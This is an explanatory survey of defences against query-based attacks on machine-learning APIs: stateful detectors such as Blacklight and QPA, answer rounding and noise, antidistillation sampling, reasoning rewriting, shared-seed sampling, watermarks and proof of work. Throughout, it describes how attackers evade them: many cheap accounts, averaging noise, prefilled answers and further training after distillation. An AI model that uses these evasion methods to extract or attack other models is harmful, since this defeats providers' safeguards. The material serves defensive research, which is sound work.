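Because hashes look random, keeping the highest ones is like drawing a random sample of the windows. But the same picture always gives the same sample, and a near-copy gives almost the same one.

A toy example uses pictures with 12 pixel values, windows of three values, fingerprints of four hashes, and a rule that flags a picture when more than two hashes match. Picture A has the values 12, 30, 75, 98, 220, 130, 160, 210, 225, 90, 40 and 20. Picture B has 14, 28, 77, 101, 218, 133, 158, 212, 223, 92, 41 and 18. All 12 values differ, but only the fourth, which changes from 98 to 101, falls into a different bin. The hashes are invented two-digit numbers.

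| Window | A, after rounding | A's hash | B, after rounding | B's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 1 | 17 | 0 0 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 | 88 | 0 1 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 1 1 4 | 42 | 1 2 4 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 4 2 | 63 | 2 4 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 2 3 | 91 | 4 2 3 | 91 |
| 6 | 2 3 4 | 05 | 2 3 4 | 05 |
| 7 | 3 4 4 | 76 | 3 4 4 | 76 |
| 8 | 4 4 1 | 29 | 4 4 1 | 29 |
| 9 | 4 1 0 | 95 | 4 1 0 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 0 0 | 54 | 1 0 0 | 54 |

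A's fingerprint is 95, 91, 88 and 76, and B's is 95, 91, 76 and 70. They share three of the four hashes, so the defence flags B.

In general, if *D* of a picture's *N* windows have changed, two fingerprints of *S* hashes share about

S · (1 − D/N)

With Blacklight's settings for CIFAR-10, the overlap stays above 25 until about half of the 3,053 windows have changed.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image collections against five attacks, and it detected every attack before the attack finished. For four of the attacks, it flagged at least 95% of the queries, starting on average between the second and the seventh query. For the fifth, the Boundary attack, it flagged between 62% and 95% of the queries, starting after 19 to 48 queries. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This result is only weak evidence that Blacklight protects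 the handwritten-digit collection, because four of the five attacks finished less than half the time on that collection even without a defence.

The researchers also ran Chen and colleagues' detector in the same way on CIFAR-10, refusing flagged queries and letting the attacker continue. It flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The detector clears its record after each detection and then waits for 50 more queries, so it can never flag more than one in 51. The comparison is a little unfair because it treats new accounts as free, while the earlier design relied entirely on their cost to deter attackers. But it is the right comparison for a provider whose attackers can get accounts for almost nothing.

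Blacklight wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of requests. On CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 caught more of the attacks that allow larger changes to the picture, but raised the false-block rate to 0.74%.

A fingerprint takes up 50 × 32 = 1,600 bytes, so a million of them fit in less than 2 gigabytes. To find a match, Blacklight looks up each of the 50 hashes in an index and picks the earlier query that appears most often. This took a few milliseconds with 100,000 stored fingerprints, and the time hardly rose as more were added.

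Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store about once a day and changing the salt. A patient attacker could then stop at each refusal and resume after the next reset. In simulations on CIFAR-10, the fastest attack needed an average of 1,092 resets to succeed, or about three years. The attacker could avoid this wait by opening 1,092 accounts if each account had its own store, but extra accounts do not help when all accounts share one.

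### How strict the threshold can be

A stricter defence catches more attack queries and also refuses more honest ones. Hooda and colleagues tried to establish how much detection a given false-positive rate allows. They assumed that the attacker adds random Gaussian noise *δ*, with standard deviation *β*, to each of a picture's *d* values. They also assumed that the feature extractor roughly preserves distances, so that for any two pictures

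K_L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U·‖x₁ − x₂‖

where *K_L* and *K_U* are constants. If *M* is the average distance between two natural pictures and *α* is the false-positive rate, their theorem amounts to

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α)

The threshold can't be much larger than the typical distance between natural pictures, or the defence would flag too many pairs of honest queries. The defence also can't detect a query that noise has moved further than the threshold. The maximum detection rate therefore falls as the attacker adds more noise and rises with the false-positive rate.

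This ceiling is much too high to help a provider choose a threshold. Suppose two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures typically differ by 0.3 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then *M* is about 0.3 × √3,072, or 16.6. Noise with *β* = 0.01 has a length of about 0.55, so the ceiling on detection is practically 100% even with no false positives. It starts to constrain the defender only when the noise is about as large as the difference between unrelated pictures. Raising *α* from 0 to 1% increases *R* by only 1%. The theorem's assumption about distances also fails for Blacklight, because its rounding can give two different pictures the same fingerprint.

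Hooda and colleagues tested the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA, a similar defence from 2023, on a million images sampled from each of two collections. Higher detection rates always came with more false positives, and more noise made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both extractors did badly once *β* exceeded 0.01. But the noise that helped the attacker avoid detection also gave a poorer estimate of which way to change the picture.

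For a shared store, the most useful detail is how the theorem counts false positives. Its *α* is the chance that two natural pictures match each other. A real query has to avoid matching every picture in the store. If the store holds *m* pictures and the comparisons are independent, the false-block rate per request is

1 − (1 − α)^m

With one false match per billion pairs, a store of a million images causes about 0.1% of queries to be wrongly blocked, and a store of ten million causes about 1%. To keep the same false-block rate as an account with 1,000 queries, a shared store of ten million needs a false-match rate per pair that is 10,000 times lower. The provider therefore has to use a stricter definition of a match as the store grows, which lets an attacker send more similar queries without being blocked. Blacklight's false-block rate of under 0.1% came from test sets of 10,000 to 50,000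 images, so a busy service could see a higher rate.

### Judging a group of queries together

In 2023, researchers published the OARS adaptive attacks, which defeated the stateful defences known at the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

In response, their system, QPA, judges groups of linked queries instead of judging each query by its single closest match. It links every new query to the most similar earlier one, provided the two are at least somewhat alike. A search then forms a large connected group, even if no two of its queries are similar enough to trigger Blacklight. Two queries' similarity is the share of hashes they have in common, and a group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

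If an adaptive attacker keeps every similarity down to 0.3, a group of 300 queries has 299 links and a summed score of about 90, while two identical copies of a holiday photograph score 1. An average would rank the photographs as more suspicious. However, the sum would also give 300 copies of a popular picture a score of 299. QPA therefore uses the scores only to select unusual groups, with a statistical test for outliers, and passes these to a small neural network that examines the pattern of links. Attack queries spread out around one point and then move to the next, whereas honest queries should cluster more haphazardly.

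QPA keeps one record for all accounts and is designed for attackers who can switch accounts at almost no cost. It reduced the success rate of the adaptive attacks to 4.08%. Across six ordinary attacks and four image collections, it flagged an average of 96% of attack queries, compared with 71% for Blacklight. But it needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight needed about five.

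Neither Blacklight nor QPA is clearly better at avoiding false blocks. Blacklight wrongly flagged 13% of harmless queries in one test on handwritten digits. Outside the handwritten-digit tests, its rates ranged from 0.03% to 0.14% and QPA's from zero to 0.18%. On CIFAR-10, QPA flagged more harmless queries than Blacklight in four of the six tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the neural network on examples of the same six attacks they tested it on, so these figures may not carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

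Detection rates can depend heavily on which version of an attack is tested. Blacklight flagged 95% of the Boundary attack's queries on ImageNet in its original tests, but only 3% in the QPA tests. This is probably because the attack had to produce one particular wrong label in the original tests, while any wrong label counted as a success in the QPA tests.

A more recent defence, proposed in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026), also looks at the model's answers. It addresses a common false alarm, in which a similarity check mistakes a fixed camera's stream of nearly identical pictures for an attack. The defence examines how the soft labels, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each class, change over time. For camera stills, they should vary without any pattern. An attacker chooses each query based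 on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift in one direction.

The defence first collects similar queries into groups. It can use a loose definition of similarity because it does not refuse a query just for matching others. It also adds secret randomness when it rounds the pixels, which makes its similarity measure harder to fool. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the defence runs the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025. The test needs the model's probabilities, which the provider has even if its API returns only labels.

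Lee and colleagues tested five attacks: Boundary, HopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight, Square and SimBA. Their clearest test used four kinds of sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen for the best overall accuracy. Each cell gives the number of sequences flagged on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet.

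| Kind of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

This is strong evidence that the soft labels help, since similarity alone could not separate attacks from camera stills at either setting. But legitimate video can also drift, for instance as a car comes closer, so testing more kinds of footage would be useful.

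In a mixed stream of queries, the new defence detected practically all attack queries. Its average false-positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, rising to 9% for the Boundary attack, while Blacklight's averages were 31% and 42%. The meaning of the 6% is unclear because Lee and colleagues define the rate both as the share of harmless queries flagged and as the share of flags that were wrong. If the defence flagged 6% of harmless queries, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse about 60,000 of them. The stream was also much harder than ordinary traffic, since 2,000 of its 7,000 harmless pictures were camera stills.

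They also ran two of the adaptive attacks from 2023 against the similarity stage alone, using 20 pictures from each collection, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries. Zero successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The test was probably also easy to pass, because the same attacks always failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and succeeded only 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet. QPA's 4.08% is therefore better evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks.

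Comparing each query with a shared record takes little computation. Without a graphics processor, Lee and colleagues' defence handled about 30,000 ImageNet queries in 2.5 minutes, or 5 milliseconds per query.

### Catching model extraction by similarity

Some attackers trying to copy a model also make new queries by slightly altering old ones, so a similarity check can detect them. PRADA, an early detector, measured the distances between queries and raised an alarm if those distances did not follow a bell-shaped distribution. Chen and colleagues considered this weak because an attacker can add queries until the distribution looks normal. SEAT, a detector from 2021, used a trained similarity measure instead. According to Hooda and colleagues, SEAT forced an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal a single model.

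If accounts cost $2 each, needing 65 of them would add $130 to the cost of the theft. At $10 each, it would add $650. This might put off a student working alone, but it would hardly trouble an organisation like the proxy network that Anthropic described, which managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, enough to steal about 300 models at 65 accounts each. The figure of 65 is an upper value, so some thefts needed fewer accounts. The number of accounts needed is also a valid measure of a defence's strength only if each new account gives the attacker a fresh start.

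With a record shared by all accounts, opening a new account would no longer hide an attacker's earlier queries, but this would help only against extraction methods that reuse queries. The equation-solving attacks of Tramèr and colleagues used random inputs, which need not resemble one another. Distillation prompts can cover the same subject in entirely different words, so a provider has to group conversations by topic and purpose to find them.

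Attackers can also use extraction to get around defences against adversarial examples. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for an adversarial example on their own machine and send only the finished picture, so a stateful defence receives a single query and has no earlier queries from the attack to compare it with. A different model trained for the same task can also work, because pictures that fool one model often fool another.

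Chen and colleagues proposed training the classifier itself on adversarial examples to cover this gap. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the most effective attack of this kind they tried from 73.8% to 14.4%. It also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%, so customers would get wrong answers more often.

### The costs of remembering everyone's queries

The most obvious drawback is that innocent duplicates get blocked. Many customers may submit the same news photograph or advertisement, and a program may resend a picture after a connection fails. If a hundred customers each send the same picture once, a provider using Blacklight's shared store answers the first and refuses the other 99, whereas a separate store for each account would lead to no refusals. If 2% of a day's requests repeat a picture that somebody has already sent, the false-block rate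 is at least 2%, however carefully the provider chose the threshold.

The provider could answer exact copies from a saved result, since this gives an attacker no new information. Resized or recompressed copies are harder to handle because they differ from the original much as attack queries do. Li, Shan and colleagues argue that mistakes have almost no effect on honest users if the provider refuses queries instead of banning accounts. This is true of occasional mistakes, but a customer with a fixed camera, whose images are all similar, could have nearly every query refused.

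The store also grows quickly. At ten million queries a day, Blacklight's fingerprints would take up 16 gigabytes a day, or 480 gigabytes a month. A large provider could afford the storage, but a larger store also produces more chance matches, which are harder to accept, so old entries have to expire. If the provider deletes entries by age, the attacker knows how long to wait between queries. Capping the number of entries is riskier. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker making one adversarial picture would pay about $1,500 for the extra queries needed to keep pushing old entries out of a private store of 10,000. In a shared store of the same size, other customers' queries would push them out at no cost to the attacker.

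Keeping queries also creates a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and stored compact descriptions partly to avoid keeping whole pictures. Blacklight's hashes reveal less, but anyone who has the salt can check whether a particular picture is in the store. A shared store can also leak information between customers. If a user submits a private photograph for the first time and the service refuses it as a near-copy, the user learns that somebody else has recently sent it. The provider can make a match harder to detect by giving the same vague message for every refusal.

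Finally, an attacker can get other people's queries refused by filling the store. Someone who submitted a shop's product photographs every morning could cause Blacklight to refuse the shop's own customers for the rest of the day. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google once charged, blocking a thousand pictures would cost $1.50 a day, and banning the account would achieve little if the attacker had others. Defences that act only on a suspicious group are harder to abuse this way, because one planted picture isn't enough to form a group. But Lee and colleagues' defence limits how many groups it tracks and drops the ones that have gone longest without a new query, so a flood of harmless but similar pictures might push out a real attack. They expected attackers to try to overwhelm similarity detectors, and their defence flagged none of the 200 sequences of noisy copies. However, that test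 measured false alarms, not whether a flood could hide an attack in progress.

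## Altering the answers

A provider can also answer every query but reveal less in each answer, for example by returning a label without the probabilities, rounding the scores, adding noise, or choosing wording that is less useful for training an imitation model. This can hinder attacks whose queries contain nothing forbidden, such as distillation, but honest customers get the altered answers too.

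### Labels and rounded scores

Returning only a label is the most extreme way to round a probability, but an API can also round less severely. Rounding hinders the equation-solving attack on logistic regression least when the probability is near 0.50. If the API shows P to two decimal places, an answer of 0.50 gives w·x + β to within 0.02, while an answer of 0.99 only places it between 4.18 and 5.29. The attacker can favour inputs that score near 0.50 and collect more equations than there are unknowns, so that the rounding errors largely cancel.

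Rounding hinders the search for an adversarial example more. If a small change to a picture lowers the model's confidence from 0.912 to 0.911, the API returns 0.91 both times, and the attacker can't tell that the change helped. They have to make larger changes or watch for a different label, which takes more queries.

One advantage of rounding when accounts are cheap is that the same query always gets the same rounded answer, so repeating it from other accounts reveals nothing new. But the attacker can still use new accounts to send more queries. If returning only labels multiplied the queries needed by 100, as in Tramèr and colleagues' worst case, an attack of 1,000 queries would grow to 100,000. If each account were banned after 1,000 queries, the attacker would need 100 accounts instead of one, which would cost $200 at the hypothetical price of $2 each.

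### Averaging away the noise

Suppose the model's true probability is *p* and the API returns *p* + *e*, where *e* is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. If the API draws a new error each time, an attacker can send the same query *n* times and average the answers. The errors are independent, so the variance of the average is nσ²/n² = σ²/n, and

standard deviation of the average = σ / √n

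With *σ* at 0.1, averaging 100 answers reduces the typical error to 0.1/10 = 0.01. The reduction depends only on the number of answers, so the 100 queries can come from 100 different accounts, and a limit on repeated queries from one account would not stop this. With 20,000 accounts, about as many as in the proxy network that Anthropic described, one query from each would reduce the error to 0.0007.

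An honest customer who asks once gets the full error of 0.1. If the true probability is 0.6 and the noise follows a bell curve, about one answer in six falls below 0.5 and gives the wrong class.

Noise raises the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, and the attacker wants to know which of two pictures scores higher when the true difference is 0.01. The difference between two averages of *n* answers has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). Reducing this to half the true difference takes 800 queries for each picture, or 1,600 for a single comparison. Attacks that combine information from many steps need fewer queries than this suggests, but noise can still force them to use many more than they otherwise would. However, an attacker can split the queries among accounts and average the answers just as easily.

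The provider can prevent simple averaging by fixing the noise for each input. It calculates *e* from the input and a secret key, so everyone who sends that exact picture gets the same error, and averaging repeated answers doesn't remove it. The calculation must leave out the account, because otherwise an attacker could send the picture from 100 accounts, receive 100 different errors, and average them out.

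This protection fails when the attacker varies the query slightly. Changing one pixel makes the input new, so it gets a new error, but the model's probability hardly moves. If 100 such variants shift the true probability by no more than 0.002, the average of their answers is still typically within about 0.01 of the right value.

The provider could instead calculate the noise from a coarse version of the input, as Blacklight rounds pixels before hashing them, so that most near-copies share an error. But a shared error disappears when the attacker subtracts one answer from another:

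(p₁ + e) − (p₂ + e) = p₁ − p₂

Someone searching for an adversarial example mainly needs that difference. Fixed noise also gives honest customers errors that they can't correct by repeating the query.

### Choosing words that harm a student model

A written answer has no score to round, but providers can withhold the probabilities of individual tokens. Many now restrict them because of extraction, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. The student can still learn a lot from the text, especially if it includes a reasoning trace, the steps the teacher writes before its final answer.

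Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing how the teacher picks each token. Normally it picks at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. Antidistillation sampling also favours tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student the attacker will use, so it estimates the harm with a smaller model of its own, the proxy. The chance of picking token *x* is proportional to

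exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λ·Δ(x) )

where *p_T(x)* is the teacher's probability for the token, *τ* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. The harm *Δ(x)* comes from two versions of the proxy:

Δ(x) = ( log p_worse(x) − log p_proxy(x) ) / ε

The provider makes the worse version by calculating once which change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its error on a set of problems, then moving the parameters a small step *ε* in that direction. Training on a token raises its probability, so if the worse proxy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token pushes the proxy towards the worse version.

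Suppose the teacher assigns two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and *Δ* is −1 for the first and 2 for the second. With *τ* = 1 and *λ* = 0.2, the weights are 0.6 × e^−0.2 = 0.49 and 0.4 × e^0.4 = 0.60. The probabilities become 45% and 55%, so the more harmful word is now more likely. A word to which the teacher assigned a tiny probability would remain very rare.

Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a proxy and student of 3 billion each, from different model families. Raising the temperature enough to push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher still scored 70%.

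Libon and colleagues estimate that the student's accuracy drops by about 40% when the teacher's drops by 20%, which is much better than random degradation but still a large loss for customers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that settings strong enough to hinder distillation often produced unnatural or incoherent text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues for testing whether the reasoning is fluent and usable as well as whether the final answer is right.

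The provider must also run both versions of the proxy for every token. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured an overhead of 2.9 times the teacher's running time for the leading defence on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their alternative, Product-of-Experts, had an overhead of 1.6 times. It mixes the teacher's probabilities with a weaker model's, which lowers the probability of the tokens where the teacher's advantage is greatest.

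### What the attacker may do

Savani and colleagues trained their student model on every answer as received, but a real attacker can choose which answers to learn from. When Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the most useful answers, its accuracy against the leading defences rose by roughly 50% in relative terms. The gain required no extra queries, so limits on accounts could not have prevented it.

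Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies three things:

- The query budget *Q* is the total number of queries the attacker can send.
- The data budget *D* is the number of different prompts they have.
- The interface profile covers how they can use the API, including what they can control in a request and what the API returns.

They repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 GSM8K prompts, at five strengths that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. In the original setting, *Q* equals *D* because the attacker sends each prompt once. Even there, cleaning up the collected text before training was enough to bring the student above its undistilled level at every strength. In the original evaluation, the student had scored below that level at the stronger settings.

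They then kept the prompts fixed and increased the number of queries. At the three weakest strengths, two queries per prompt were enough to recover almost all of the accuracy the defence had taken away. The extra queries cost little if accounts are cheap. If the provider bans accounts after 1,000 queries, the attacker needs six accounts to send 5,231 prompts once and 11 to send them twice. At $2 per account, the attacker spends another $10 on accounts to undo most of the defence.

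Libon and colleagues also suggest deriving the query budget from the harm to honest users. If the defence makes the teacher answer correctly only 70% of the time, and attempts are independent, a user needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts per prompt to get a correct answer. The provider has to allow those retries, so it should assume that an attacker with 5,231 prompts will send about 7,500 queries. A stronger defence produces more wrong answers, so the provider has to allow attackers more queries. With budgets set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the higher defence strengths.

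The last change to the interface let customers write the opening words of the model's answer, as some APIs do. This added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy, and with larger query budgets the defence lost nearly all its effect at every strength. DeepSeek offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider that relies on altered text has good reason to remove the feature too, even though some customers use it to control the format of an answer.

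These tests covered one defence and one set of school maths problems, but they show that the original result depended on an unusually passive attacker.

An attacker can also keep training the student after distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to problems that a program can check, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained small students on answers altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. The altered answers harmed the students at first, but after reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as one trained on normal answers, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The harm lasted only at the highest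 strength, which also made the teacher nearly useless to everyone.

The student models in that test had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a large company's model might respond differently. But the companies accused of distilling Claude have good reason to keep training their models after distillation, so a defence tested without that further training probably looks stronger than it is.

### Rewriting or hiding the reasoning

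A provider can have a second model rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning, instead of changing tokens as the teacher generates them. Ma and colleagues instructed a language model to keep the final answer and general meaning but make the reasoning worse as training data. They then had another model propose new instructions, trained proxy students on the resulting rewrites, and kept the instructions that reduced the students' accuracy most.

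The best version cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. The rewriting model had about 120 billion parameters, compared with the teacher's 7 billion, and Ma and colleagues say that it corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, and one 17 times larger than the teacher would be far too expensive to run on every answer.

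They also tested two adaptive attackers, one who paraphrased the reasoning before training on it and one who gave more weight to the informative steps. Both trained even worse students. However, the paraphrasing tool worked on one sentence at a time. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) argues that such tools can't reliably remove larger structural changes, and it simulates a modern attacker with a general language model. Allouah and colleagues found that trace rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of the reasoning, which final-answer scores would not reveal.

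Many providers now hide the full reasoning and return only a summary with the answer, but this doesn't seem to protect much either. Javaheri and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that, after reinforcement learning, student models trained on what the APIs reveal did about as well as those trained on the full hidden reasoning. The students were again small, with 3 billion parameters, and all the tasks were mathematical. More generally, the parts of an answer that help an attacker also help legitimate users. Leaving steps out of a proof hinders a mathematician's work as well as a competitor's training.

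### Nine simpler defences compared

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of simpler defences that a provider could apply to a finished answer. Three paraphrased the answer, three replaced a share of answers with deliberately wrong ones, one removed the reasoning, and two cut off long answers. A student model with 7 billion parameters was trained on a 14-billion-parameter teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts. It was then tested on MATH-500 for mathematics, HumanEval+ for programming, and MT-Bench, where a model grades conversation out of 10.

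The last column below applies Jiang's measurements of lost accuracy to the teacher's undefended maths score.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation | Maths answers as customers get them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78.4% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
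| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75.2% |

Removing the reasoning was the only alteration that had much effect on the student model, and only in mathematics. The other differences in maths and programming scores could easily be due to chance. For example, HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the difference between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems. Deliberate errors hurt honest customers far more than the student. With 30% of answers wrong, customers lost 18 percentage points of maths accuracy and the student lost about one.

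The 12.6% for removed reasoning is odd, because deleting the steps after the model has finished should not change its final answer. The drop probably comes from how the test produced or read the shortened answers. A provider can let the model reason in private and still return a correct result, so its customers would lose the explanation but keep most of the accuracy.

The test may also make the defences look weaker than they are. The student was already a capable model, and the main measure compares the defended student with an undefended one, not with its own level before distillation. If normal distillation taught the student little, no defence could have prevented much learning. Jiang used models from the same family and did not test antidistillation sampling or Ma and colleagues' rewriting. On the other hand, the attacker was as simple as possible, sending each prompt once and training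 on the answers, which may make the defences look stronger than they are.

### Giving different accounts the same randomness

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, leave the quality of every answer unchanged and try to make answers from different accounts repeat one another. A language model's answer depends on the query and on the random numbers that decide each choice of token. Ordinarily, every request gets new random numbers. Under lossless sampling, the provider chooses them in four steps:

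1. It sorts the query into one of *p* groups by meaning.
2. It counts how many queries this account has now sent in that group.
3. It combines the group and the count into a seed, a starting value for a random number generator with a secret key.
4. It generates the answer with those random numbers.

A single account never uses the same seed twice. Its answers follow the model's normal probabilities and are independent of one another, exactly as without the defence. But all accounts share one seed for their first query in a group, a different one for their second, and so on. If 50 accounts each ask an identical question once, they all get the same answer, whereas one account asking it 50 times would get 50 independent answers.

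The mathematics is easiest for a program that takes no queries and just produces random pictures. Suppose an attacker has *K* accounts and takes *T* samples from each. With normal sampling, the bound on the gap between the student's error on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With shared randomness, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, because every account returns the same samples. At 50 accounts, this makes the bound about seven times larger. For real queries, Diao and colleagues' bound shows a clear loss for the attacker only if the attacker's queries fall into far fewer groups than the attacker has accounts.

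In their language tests, a teacher with 397 billion parameters answered ten phrasings of each prompt. Prompts in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting. Students still learned a good deal:

| Test | Student | Gain with normal sampling, points | Gain with lossless sampling, points | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 | 19.1 | 64% |
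| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 49.5 | 36.4 | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 | 8.9 | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 26.5 | 21.4 | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 8.5 | 56% |

The ten phrasings probably help the defence. An attacker who asks thousands of different questions gets different answers even when the random numbers match.

Accurate sorting also matters. In a test with an image generator and 50 accounts, the researchers scored how far the student's pictures were from real ones, so a lower score meant a better copy. The student scored 8.50 with normal sampling and 29.8 with fully shared randomness and perfect sorting. With both the strength of sharing and the accuracy of sorting set to 0.7, it scored 9.20, barely worse than with no defence.

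This is the only method here that directly reduces the value of an additional account. It does so only while each account's use is limited, because an attacker could otherwise collect any number of independent answers from a single account. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who worked out the groups could arrange queries to avoid shared seeds. They also expect less protection against an attacker trying to copy a model's general abilities, because those queries would spread over many groups.

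The method is lossless only for each account taken separately. If two students with new accounts entered the same essay prompt, they would get the same essay, and a teacher might accuse them of copying. Researchers who test a model from many accounts would underestimate the variety of its outputs, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access without shared randomness.

### Proving the copying afterwards

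Watermarks put a recognisable pattern into answers, which does not stop copying but lets the provider show later that another model learned from those answers. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret association between a trigger and a response into 10% of the reasoning traces. With five test queries, they detected it in one student model in all 100 trials and in another in 55 of 100, with no false alarms for either. With twenty queries, they detected it in the second model in 99 trials. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which matters if the result is used to support an accusation of theft.

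Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, marked the teacher's answers with a behaviour, such as ending with a follow-up question. They trained 63 students from three model families. The students showed the behaviour 88.9%, 80.9% and 45.2% as often as the teacher, depending on the family. They left the problem of attackers who rewrite the answers to later work.

Watermarks work the same way however many accounts the attacker used, and they have little effect on customers. But the provider can check for a watermark only after the model has been copied, and only if it can query the suspected copy.

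### Who pays for altered answers

Altered answers, unlike a content filter, can affect every customer, though some will hardly notice. For example, a photo app that only needs the label "dog" loses nothing if the API stops returning probabilities.

Altering the scores does much more harm to a bank that uses them to rank suspicious payments. If its staff can check 1,000 payments a day and 5,000 have a rounded score of 0.99, they can no longer tell from the scores which to check first. An insurer estimating a 2% risk can't use an answer with a typical error of 10 percentage points.

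Hiding or rewriting a model's reasoning mainly affects people who need to check it or learn from it, such as students and researchers. People who only want the final answer may not care, as long as that answer is still right.

Paraphrasing is worst for customers who need exact wording. In Jiang's tests, it broke working code, which lowered the programming score of the answers customers received from 98.8% to between 87% and 90%. Copied models trained on the paraphrased answers scored between 90% and 93%, so they wrote slightly better code than paying customers received.

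A provider can limit these drawbacks by withholding answers in only one narrow field. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity queries reportedly foiled an attempt to distil its abilities in that field. The policy hurts security professionals, but other customers still get complete answers.

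## Making queries cost more and answers harder to pool

A provider can also try to make answers harder to collect. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this against model extraction. One is to charge more for queries that reveal more about the model. The other is to give each account its answers in a different form, so that an attacker who splits the work among many accounts can't simply combine the results.

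### A puzzle before every answer

Proof of work is evidence that a computer has carried out a certain amount of calculation. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed making customers supply it before they can read an answer. Their scheme uses HashCash, a puzzle built on a hash function. The provider sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer tries different endings until the hash of the whole string begins with *k* binary zeros. The computer can only guess, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so

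expected number of guesses = 2^k

If the hash must have twenty zero bits, finding a solution takes about a million guesses on average, and each extra zero bit doubles the work. The provider checks the solution by computing one hash.

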